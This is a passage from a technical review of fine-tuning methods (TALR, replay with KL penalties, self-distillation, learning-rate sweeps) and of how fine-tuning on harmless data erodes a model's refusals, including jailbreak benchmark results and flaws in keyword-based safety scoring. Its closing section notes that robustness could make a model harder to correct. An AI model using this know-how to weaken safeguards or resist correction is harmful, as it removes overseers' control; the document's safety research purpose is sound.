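At the higher learning rate, TALR preserved 12 more points of general ability than ordinary SFT but scored 1.6 points lower on the new skill. Lowering the learning rate of ordinary SFT preserved 31 more points and reduced the new-skill score by 2.4. At least on this task, TALR makes a high rate less harmful, but a high rate is still not a good choice.

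TALR also does badly when the hard tokens are what the model has to learn, such as names it has never seen, which it finds improbable. On the facts about invented authors, *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* reports about 63% accuracy with TALR on both models, compared with 83% for SFT. The evidence therefore suggests that TALR makes retention somewhat more robust but often reduces the gain on the target task.

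### Replay and KL penalties

Ordinary SFT has no term for the model's other abilities. Replay adds one:

L_total = L_new + λ L_replay

The constant λ sets how strongly training protects the old behaviour. The replay loss can be the usual loss for predicting the next token of old text. Alternatively, it can be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities θ have moved from the original model's probabilities π:

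KL(π ‖ θ) = Σ π log(π/θ)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. If the original model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.37. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed.

Engineers rarely have the original pretraining data, but a language model can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a text, and it produced medical abstracts, retellings of fairy tales and Python code. They then fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. With a KL penalty on the generated text, the model learned Verilog, and its scores on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge barely fell. Scores on multiple-choice tests usually fall less than scores on tests with written answers, so the result may overstate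 how much the model kept.

The KL penalty worked just as well on text from another model's pretraining data. The ordinary next-token loss on that text made forgetting worse than it was without replay, probably because it trained the model to imitate yet another unfamiliar source. The KL penalty only discourages changes in the model's predictions, so the text doesn't have to come from the model's own pretraining data.

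### Why replay allows high rates

Without replay, a low learning rate protects old abilities but needs proportionally more steps. Marek and colleagues found that replay removed most of this trade-off in models with 6 million weights. When they mixed English text into the Spanish training batches, the models could train at a high learning rate and reach the same Spanish loss much sooner, without the severe forgetting of English that such a rate otherwise caused.

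A one-weight example shows why. Let w be the change in a weight, and suppose the new task's loss is ½(w − 1)² while the old task's loss rises by 200w². Fine-tuning on the new task alone moves the weight by 1 and raises the old task's loss by 200. If training minimises the sum of the two losses, the weight moves by only 1/401, or about 0.0025, and the old task's loss rises by about 0.001. The model then has to learn the new task through weights that the old task doesn't depend on.

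Replay also makes the training loss a much better guide to which learning rates are safe. In the example, gradient descent on the new loss alone is stable at any rate below 2, so a rate of 1 looks fine while it ruins the old ability. With replay, the combined loss has a curvature of 401, which lowers the limit to about 0.005, and a rate of 1 would make the training loss diverge. Below the limit, each step corrects some of the damage done by earlier ones.

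This works only if the model has spare capacity. When Marek and colleagues used a strong KL penalty, their models that were too small or had trained on too much text failed to reach the target loss on Spanish within 100 epochs. In the terms of the example, almost every direction in a model without spare capacity is steep for the old task, so the model can't learn the new task without harming the old one. Lowering the learning rate can't create spare capacity. Across models of different sizes, though, replay reduced forgetting much more than extra size did.

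There is therefore evidence that replay makes both target gains and retention robust, as long as the model has spare capacity. The Llama experiment shows that replay can work in a larger model, but the evidence about high learning rates comes from the models with 6 million weights.

### How self-distillation fine-tuning works

SFT trains a model on answers that someone else wrote, which is called off-policy training. On-policy training uses answers the model has just produced itself, so the training data change along with the model. Reinforcement learning is on-policy, but it needs a way to score answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method that needs only example answers.

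SDFT uses the same model in two roles, a student that receives only the question and a teacher that also receives the example answer in its prompt. Each training step has four parts:

1. The student writes an answer to the question.
2. The teacher computes its probabilities for the next token at every point in the student's answer.
3. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, by lowering the KL divergence between them.
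4. The teacher's weights move a small part of the way, such as 1%, towards the student's new weights.

SDFT needs a teacher that is both competent and close to the original model. On a tool-use dataset, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems on its own and all of them with the example answer in its prompt. The teacher's predictions had a KL divergence of 0.68 from the original model's, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT, so SDFT's target is closer to the starting point. *iSDFT* (2026) still describes SDFT as the choice that most favours new learning, because the student is trained to match the teacher fully rather than partially.

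Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model three tasks in a row. With SDFT, the model kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with SFT the earlier skills quickly declined. SDFT also taught facts about natural disasters in 2025 better, with 89% of answers fully correct compared with 80% for SFT.

The method needs a model that can learn well from an example in its prompt. On chemistry questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-weight model, but beat it by 4 points at 7 billion and 7 points at 14 billion. The student can also learn unwanted patterns from the teacher, such as opening with "Based on the text" when it has received no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly prevented this.

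### Does on-policy training prevent forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute SDFT's retention to its on-policy data. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) had already argued in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning (RL) forgets less than SFT. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) argued in the most detail, in *Retaining by Doing*, that on-policy data is the reason RL forgets less.

The study compared SFT with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that generates several answers to each question and favours the better ones. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on arithmetic puzzles, SFT gained 25.5 points on the puzzles and lost 36.4 on other tests, while GRPO gained 60.4 and lost nothing. GRPO usually includes a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference in most settings. REINFORCE, an older method that doesn't compare answers within a group, learned less than GRPO, but its forgetting was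 similarly low on most tasks. The source of the training data was therefore the most likely cause of the difference in forgetting between SFT and GRPO.

Further experiments supported this. SFT still caused severe forgetting when the original model generated all the training answers at the start. When the model instead generated new answers before each epoch, it learned as much as with ordinary SFT and forgot little or nothing.

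Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a model whose answers form two clusters, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. SFT penalises the model for giving a low probability to any example answer, so it can pull probability out of the old cluster to cover the new answers. On-policy training mostly moves the new cluster into place. In a simulation with two bell curves, SFT lost 12% of the overlap with the old cluster by the time it had learned the new one, while on-policy training left the old cluster largely intact. When the model had only one curve to represent both clusters, on-policy training forgot slightly more than SFT. The explanation therefore depends on the model already keeping the two kinds of answer apart.

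Chen and colleagues tested a learning rate of 1e-5 instead of 1e-4 for SFT on the model's own answers. The lower rate reduced forgetting but didn't match the higher rate on the new task, even after ten epochs. The two rates differ by a factor of ten, though, so a rate between them might work better. Joshi and colleagues revisited these settings with SFT on the published example answers and found that lower learning rates and smaller batches removed most of the forgetting.

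On MMLU with the 8-billion-weight Llama, tuned SFT did at least as well as GRPO, which gained 12.0 points and forgot 1.2. GRPO still did better with the 1-billion-weight model, gaining 8.7 points with almost no forgetting, while SFT gained 6.2 and forgot 2.7. Joshi and colleagues left out the arithmetic puzzles, where GRPO's lead had been largest, because the example answers contained no reasoning.

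### What self-distillation adds after tuning

Joshi and colleagues also ran SDFT at the same learning rates and batch sizes as SFT. The table gives the best target gain of each method when forgetting had to stay within a limit:

| Task | Method | Up to 2 points of forgetting | Up to 3 points of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Tool use | SFT | 25.1 | 28.5 |
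| Tool use | SDFT | 27.1 | 28.5 |
| Legal exam | SFT | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Legal exam | SDFT | 8.6 | 18.5 |

SDFT and SFT performed about equally on chemistry and tool use. On the legal exam, SDFT gained 18.5 points and SFT gained 7.3 when forgetting was limited to 3 points. The gap shrank to 1.3 points when the limit was 2. SDFT also did better on this task without a fixed limit. Its best overall run gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 to forgetting, compared with 23.3 and 9.9 for SFT, and its mathematics score fell by 2 points instead of 19. SDFT had a similar advantage on the 14-billion-weight model.

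SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. On all three tasks, it took a larger increase in the rate to raise forgetting from 2 points to 12 with SDFT than with SFT. Beyond 12 points, the losses were usually still smaller than with SFT. When a model learned chemistry and then tool use at 5e-5, it kept its chemistry ability with SDFT but lost it with SFT. Lowering the SFT rate to 1e-5 and using smaller batches for the second task prevented this loss.

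But SDFT still needed tuning, since high learning rates could cause catastrophic forgetting with it too. On the legal exam, choosing the run with the best new-task score added 0.1 points of gain and 3.1 points of forgetting. These results show that on-policy data is neither necessary for good retention nor enough to guarantee it, though it may still reduce forgetting.

SDFT can also retain earlier abilities because it fails to learn the new task. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained four models on tool use. With Llama-3.1-8B, SDFT left the average score on five tests of earlier abilities unchanged but lowered tool-use accuracy from 52.6% to 35.1%, while SFT raised it to 66.0%. They suggest that a student's early answers in an unfamiliar domain are often wrong, which makes the teacher's guidance unreliable. A theoretical study, *Learning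 without Overwriting* (2026), finds little difference between self-distillation and SFT in learning a single task, but its result doesn't rule out such failures in practice.

Zhu and colleagues tested a variant of SDFT that keeps the teacher but drops the on-policy data. It compares teacher and student along the example answer instead of an answer the student writes. With all four models, this variant learned tool use better than SFT and retained more, though by less than a point each time. SDFT retained more than the variant in three of the four, so on-policy data probably helps retention beyond the benefit of having a teacher.

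There is evidence that SDFT makes retention more robust on tasks the model can already partly do, but whether the target gain is also robust depends on the model and the task. SDFT also takes more resources to train. Shenfeld and colleagues put its training time at about four times that of SFT, while Joshi and colleagues estimate that training takes 1.9 times the resources. Even by the lower estimate, one SDFT run uses nearly as many resources as trying SFT at two learning rates.

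## What learning-rate robustness means for deploying adapted models

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and engineers may not notice unless they test for it. Lower learning rates usually reduce this damage but don't always prevent it. A claim that a model is robust to the learning rate is useful only if it specifies which abilities were tested and how much decline was allowed.

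### Safety loss from harmless data

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as how to steal a car. Ordinary fine-tuning data contain few refusals or none, so the training loss does little or nothing to preserve this behaviour. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning damaged refusals far more than general skills. The model's internal signal for refusing survived, but a stronger signal for complying overrode it in the last layers. A few safety examples restored the refusals. LoRA also reduced the damage, but less so with more training data.

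Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, asked how much of this damage comes from poor training settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 everyday instructions with answers, and then gave it 520 harmful requests. With the default settings, which included a learning rate of 2e-5, 15.96% of its answers were unsafe. They then tuned the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation, which combines the gradients of several batches into one update. Unsafe answers fell to 4.62%, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions, rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. On Alpaca, another instruction dataset, unsafe answers fell from 18.46% to 8.08%, but the MT-Bench score also fell, from 4.98 to 4.67.

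These comparisons don't isolate the learning rate, because the tuned runs could differ in all four settings. A separate test of training length shows its effect more clearly. At 5e-5, unsafe answers stayed common however long training lasted, but at a lower rate their share fell from 15.56% to 8.56% with more epochs. Safety didn't recover in Ren and colleagues' long runs on mathematical reasoning, so longer training doesn't reliably restore it.

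The choice of data also affects safety. After Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from ORCA, a dataset of instructions with detailed explanations, 0% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. With 50,000 examples, the rate was 0.19%.

### What the safety scores measure

The headline figures of 16% and 5% come from keyword matching, which counts an answer as safe if it contains any phrase from a fixed list. The list includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "illegal", "As an" and "Hello!". An answer that opens with "Hello!" and then gives harmful instructions counts as safe. So does one that says something is illegal before explaining how to do it, much like the answers Ren and colleagues' model gave after fine-tuning. A refusal that contains none of the listed phrases counts as unsafe. Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 (safe)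 to 5 (fully harmful). The Dolly model's average rating fell from 1.59 to 1.34 after tuning, so the improvement wasn't only due to the keyword list.

The gains were much smaller on WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. The table compares default fine-tuning on Dolly, tuned settings, and a method that averages the model's weights during training. AdvBench contains 520 undisguised harmful requests.

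| Model and test | Default | Tuned | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, unsafe on AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, unsafe on WildJailbreak | 57.5% | 48.9% | 37.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, score on harmless prompts | 80.5% | 74.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, unsafe on AdvBench | 63.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, unsafe on WildJailbreak | 83.1% | 66.7% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, score on harmless prompts | 88.6% | 80.0% | 87.6% |
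| Phi-3-3B, unsafe on AdvBench | 49.0% | 18.3% | 1.5% |
| Phi-3-3B, unsafe on WildJailbreak | 80.0% | 65.7% | 49.4% |
| Phi-3-3B, score on harmless prompts | 82.9% | 77.6% | 78.6% |

After tuning, the models still gave unsafe answers to between half and two thirds of the disguised requests. The comparison doesn't include the models before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of this weakness they already had. Tuning also lowered the scores on complex but harmless prompts by 5 to 9 points, so some of the apparent gain in safety may come from the models refusing more requests of all kinds.

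### Averaging the weights

The averaging method keeps a running average of the model's weights. If θₜ are the weights at step t and θ̄ₜ is the average, then

θ̄ₜ = μθ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − μ)θₜ

The average starts at the original model, and a larger μ gives more weight to earlier values. With μ = 0.25, 2.70% of answers were unsafe after training on Dolly, and the MT-Bench score was 4.33, slightly below the 4.46 of default fine-tuning. With μ = 0.4, no answers were unsafe by the keyword measure, but the MT-Bench score fell to 3.29.

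Kim and colleagues' formula doesn't support their argument that the average retains safety knowledge from the original model. At μ = 0.25, the original weights make up about 0.1% of the average after five steps and about a millionth after ten, so the average would be almost the same as the current weights. The training code may pull the model back towards its starting point more strongly than the formula does.

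A simpler experiment gives better support for the general idea. When Kim and colleagues mixed the fine-tuned weights directly with the original ones, the model gave fewer unsafe answers as the original weights' share increased, while MT-Bench scores stayed fairly steady. Engineers can mix weights this way after training and test several proportions without retraining.

### When a low rate is not enough

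A low learning rate does less to preserve a model's safety if its safety training was weak. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with LoRA on seven harmless tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation, at learning rates of 2e-5 and 2e-4. Before fine-tuning, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 65.5% of the requests in one safety test, compared with 12.75% for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 9.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Mistral became substantially less safe even at 2e-5, which is a low rate for LoRA.

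The higher rate made all three models less safe on most tasks, but it usually gave better accuracy on the new task. An engineer who chose the rate by accuracy alone would tend to choose the less safe model. The study tested only two rates, a factor of ten apart, so a rate between them might have kept most of the accuracy with less loss of safety.

Safety examples can help when the learning rate alone doesn't. *DataRx* proposes choosing them by comparing the model's own answer to a harmful request with the refusal in a safety dataset, and preferring examples where the model's internal representation of its answer is furthest from a refusal. With one safety example for every 100 task examples, random examples from the public Aegis dataset reduced Llama3's average share of unsafe answers from 20.2% to 7.5%, while examples chosen by the new method reduced it to 4.3%. For Mistral, the new method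 reduced the share from 78.8% to 30.0%, which is still high. Random examples from another public dataset made Llama3 and Qwen2.5 less safe, so data labelled as safety data won't necessarily help. Safer models also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

### How a harmless update can reach safety-relevant directions

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* for why fine-tuning on harmless data can affect safety. They assume that a model's safety depends mainly on a small number of directions in weight space, along which its safe behaviour changes sharply. A random update would barely move the weights in these directions. In a model with 7 billion weights and 1,000 such directions, only about one seven-millionth of the update's squared length would lie along them.

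Fine-tuning updates aren't random, however, and their direction changes during training. Let x be a direction that doesn't affect safety and y one that does, and suppose the fine-tuning loss is

L = −x − cxy

At the starting point, x = y = 0, the loss slopes only along x, so the first step leaves y unchanged. Once x has grown, the loss also slopes along y. After training for a time t, which in gradient descent is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, x is about t and y is about ½ct². If the curvature of the safety loss along y is λ, that loss rises by

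½λy² ≈ ⅛λc²t⁴

With λ = 100 and c = 0.1, the rise is 0.125 at t = 1 and 2 at t = 2. Doubling the time multiplies the rise by 16, so a model could look safe early in training and become unsafe soon after. This is a reason to doubt defences that only check whether the first updates avoid the sensitive directions.

With a fixed number of steps, multiplying the learning rate by five would cause 625 times the damage in this early phase. But the theory predicts the same damage if engineers divide the learning rate by five and take five times as many steps, so it doesn't explain why higher rates cause more forgetting at the same training loss.

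The argument depends on strong conditions. The simplest version assumes the original model behaves perfectly on the safety data, which is far from true of Mistral. It also treats training as a smooth path, with no Adam and no random batches. The fine-tuning loss must also bend the path towards the sensitive directions, which corresponds to a nonzero c in the example. Measuring this bending in a large model takes too much computation, so nobody has shown how often it happens.

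The paper describes safety loss as inevitable under these conditions, but in its experiments the loss varied widely between models. After full fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B's average harmfulness score, on the same scale of 1 to 5, rose from 1.24 to 3.42. Llama-3.2-3B's score rose only from 1.11 to 1.38, and with LoRA it did not rise, ending at 1.10.

### A test for robustness

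The safe learning-rate range gives robustness a definition that engineers can test. For each learning rate η in a sweep, let G(η) be the target gain and F(η) the forgetting, and let G\* be the best gain at any rate. With a gain margin m and a forgetting limit f, a rate is safe if

G(η) ≥ G\* − m and F(η) ≤ f

The width of the range is its highest rate divided by its lowest. Engineers have to state m and f before the sweep, because otherwise they can choose limits that make almost any method look robust.

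Cho and colleagues' sweep on Qwen3-1.7B shows how much the limit matters. With a gain margin of 3 points and a limit of 5 points on the fall in the average score across the four earlier tests, the rates 1e-7, 1e-6 and 3e-6 pass, which suggests a 30-fold range. The rate 3e-7 fails because of its low gain, which is probably noise. If the 5-point limit applies to each test instead of the average, only 1e-7 passes. That was the lowest rate tested, so the true range could extend further down.

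Refusals need their own limit, because an average over many abilities can hide a large loss of safety. The fewer questions a test has, the larger the limit must be. On the 97-question ToolUse test, the standard error of a score near 68% is almost 5 points, so a gain margin of 1 point would mostly reflect chance. With 520 harmful requests and 5% unsafe answers, the standard error is about 1 point. Even a model that gives no unsafe answers to 520 requests could have a true unsafe-answer rate of up to about 0.6% on requests of the same kind.

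### Finding a good rate with fewer runs

A full sweep can take a lot of computation, because every run needs both training and a long list of tests. Joshi and colleagues found in their main sweep that lower rates can prevent most forgetting while giving up little of the gain. They also developed two ways to reduce the computation needed.

The first reduces the number of tests. On the chemistry task, Joshi and colleagues checked whether testing only three of their nine categories of earlier abilities would have led them to select the same runs as testing all nine. Of the 84 possible groups of three, 23 gave the same selections for both SFT and self-distillation. They picked one made up of MMLU for general knowledge, MATH for mathematics and WildGuardTest for refusals. Using this group then led to the same selections as the full set on tool use and the bar exam.

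A group of three tests can select the right run because most of the scores rise and fall together. But 61 of the 84 groups failed on the first task, so engineers need one full sweep on a reference task to find a suitable group. Even a suitable group doesn't show whether the other six abilities survived, so they should still run every test on the final model.

The second method reduces the number of runs:

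1. Start with the smallest batch size and train at the middle learning rate on the list.
2. If forgetting exceeds 2 points, continue with the middle of the lower rates. Otherwise, continue with the middle of the higher rates. Repeat until no rates are left.
3. Take the run with the highest target gain minus forgetting, and try the next larger batch size at the same rate. Repeat the search at that batch size only if the result improves.

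With seven learning rates, step 2 needs three runs, and the larger batch adds a fourth. Joshi and colleagues applied this procedure to the results of their full sweep, where it would have used four of the 21 runs per task. On chemistry and tool use, it selected the same run as the full sweep. On the bar exam, it selected a run whose gain minus forgetting was 2.7 points lower. The search probably missed the best run because it turns back towards lower rates as soon as forgetting exceeds 2 points, and that run's forgetting was far higher.

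An engineer with a strict forgetting limit is right to turn back. The search in step 2 then finds the upper end of the safe range, and a similar search based on target gain could find the lower end. Both searches assume that results change steadily with the learning rate. In Ren and colleagues' short runs on long reasoning, the lower rate did more damage, so such a search could have moved in the wrong direction.

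### Why training gives no warning

The easiest safeguard would be a measurement during training that shows when a run is damaging earlier abilities. In Joshi and colleagues' runs, neither the loss on the new task nor the distance the weights moved showed this. They measured that distance in several ways, including the overall length of the change and the largest change to any one weight.

Kim and colleagues found that models whose weights had moved further from the original tended to give more unsafe answers. The two findings may be compatible. Distance could distinguish very gentle runs from very aggressive ones, but not runs that moved about equally far. The studies also measured different things, one refusals and the other an average over nine kinds of ability.

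A distance treats every direction alike, although some directions matter far more than others. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* tests a score that weights each part of the change by the curvature of the safety loss. If Δ is the change in the weights and F the matrix of those curvatures, the score is

ΔᵀFΔ

The score has the same form as the quadratic estimate of forgetting. After full fine-tuning, it was mostly higher for the datasets that made the models less safe, with one clear exception. After LoRA, which many engineers use, it didn't track harm reliably. It also covers only the behaviour represented in the sample used to compute F. For now, engineers have to test the abilities directly.

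### Who sets the rate in a hosted service

Many companies fine-tune through a provider's service and never see the weights. OpenAI's reference page *Create fine-tuning job* lists three settings for supervised fine-tuning: batch size, number of epochs and a learning-rate multiplier. Each can be a number or "auto". The multiplier scales a base rate that the page doesn't give, so a customer who sets it to 2 doubles the rate without knowing whether it went from 1e-5 to 2e-5 or from 1e-4 to 2e-4. The page suggests a smaller rate to avoid overfitting but doesn't mention the loss of earlier abilities.

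A customer can still test different values to find a safe range of multipliers. That range applies only to the same base model and service, because the hidden base rate may differ elsewhere. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job*, the equivalent page for its Azure service, also lists a learning-rate multiplier.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The last listed change takes effect on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Customers who then move to open models will have to choose the absolute learning rate themselves and take over any safety testing OpenAI did.

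Testing a fine-tuned model before deployment can matter more than controlling the learning rate. In documentation from early 2025, Microsoft describes two checks on Azure. The first looks for harmful content in the training data, and the job fails if it finds too much. The second tests the fine-tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. Only the second could catch damage from harmless data. Neither would reveal that a model has become worse at arithmetic, so customers need their own tests for everything except safety.

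### What a publisher could report

Anyone who publishes an adapter can make its risks much easier to judge. A learning rate alone says little, because its effect depends on the other settings. A useful report would include:

- the exact base checkpoint, and whether its developer had decayed the learning rate
- the peak learning rate, schedule, batch size and number of steps
- for LoRA, the rank, the factor α and the starting values of A and B
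- target gain and forgetting for each test, with written answers as well as multiple choice
- unsafe answers before and after fine-tuning, on both plain and disguised requests, and how the publisher scored them
- the safe learning-rate range, with its gain margin, forgetting limit and number of seeds
- any failed runs, and important abilities that the publisher didn't test

Some of this takes no extra work. For example, the record OpenAI returns for a supervised fine-tuning job includes the batch size, the learning-rate multiplier and the number of epochs. The safe range of learning rates takes the most effort to find, but it is also the most useful item for someone retraining the adapter on slightly different data.

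### Rules based on compute

Regulators also have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models use computation as an indicative criterion. A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

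Ordinary fine-tuning is far below that threshold. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a company would have to fine-tune all its weights on about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. A run on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, repeated for two epochs, uses 10 million tokens. The amount of computation also doesn't depend on the learning rate. Joshi and colleagues' two runs on tool use took essentially the same amount, but the model trained at the higher rate forgot far more. A compute threshold may be a reasonable way to decide who has to write documentation, but it doesn't measure how much of its pretrained ability a model has lost.

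### What a wide safe range leaves open

A wide range of learning rates is known to be safe only for the abilities that were tested. A model could keep its scores in mathematics, programming and English refusals at every rate in the range and still stop refusing requests in another language. Kim and colleagues found a gap between plain and disguised requests, which shows how uneven even a single ability can be.

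Resistance to change could also make a model harder to correct later. Suppose a correction has loss ½(w − 1)², where w is the change in a weight, and a protective penalty adds ½kw². The ideal change is 1, but training with the penalty moves the weight by only 1/(1 + k), which is a tenth of the correction when k = 9. Replay that preserves all of a model's old predictions would also preserve its mistakes.

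This is an inference from how the methods work, and the experiments described here didn't test it. It may not apply to every kind of robustness. The base models that Watts and colleagues pretrained towards flatter regions could still learn new tasks, so less forgetting doesn't have to mean less learning. Engineers could check by giving each adapted model a known, harmless fault, such as an outdated fact, and comparing how many examples and training steps each model needs to correct it. If the most robust models needed many more, engineers would have to remove or weaken the protection before making corrections.
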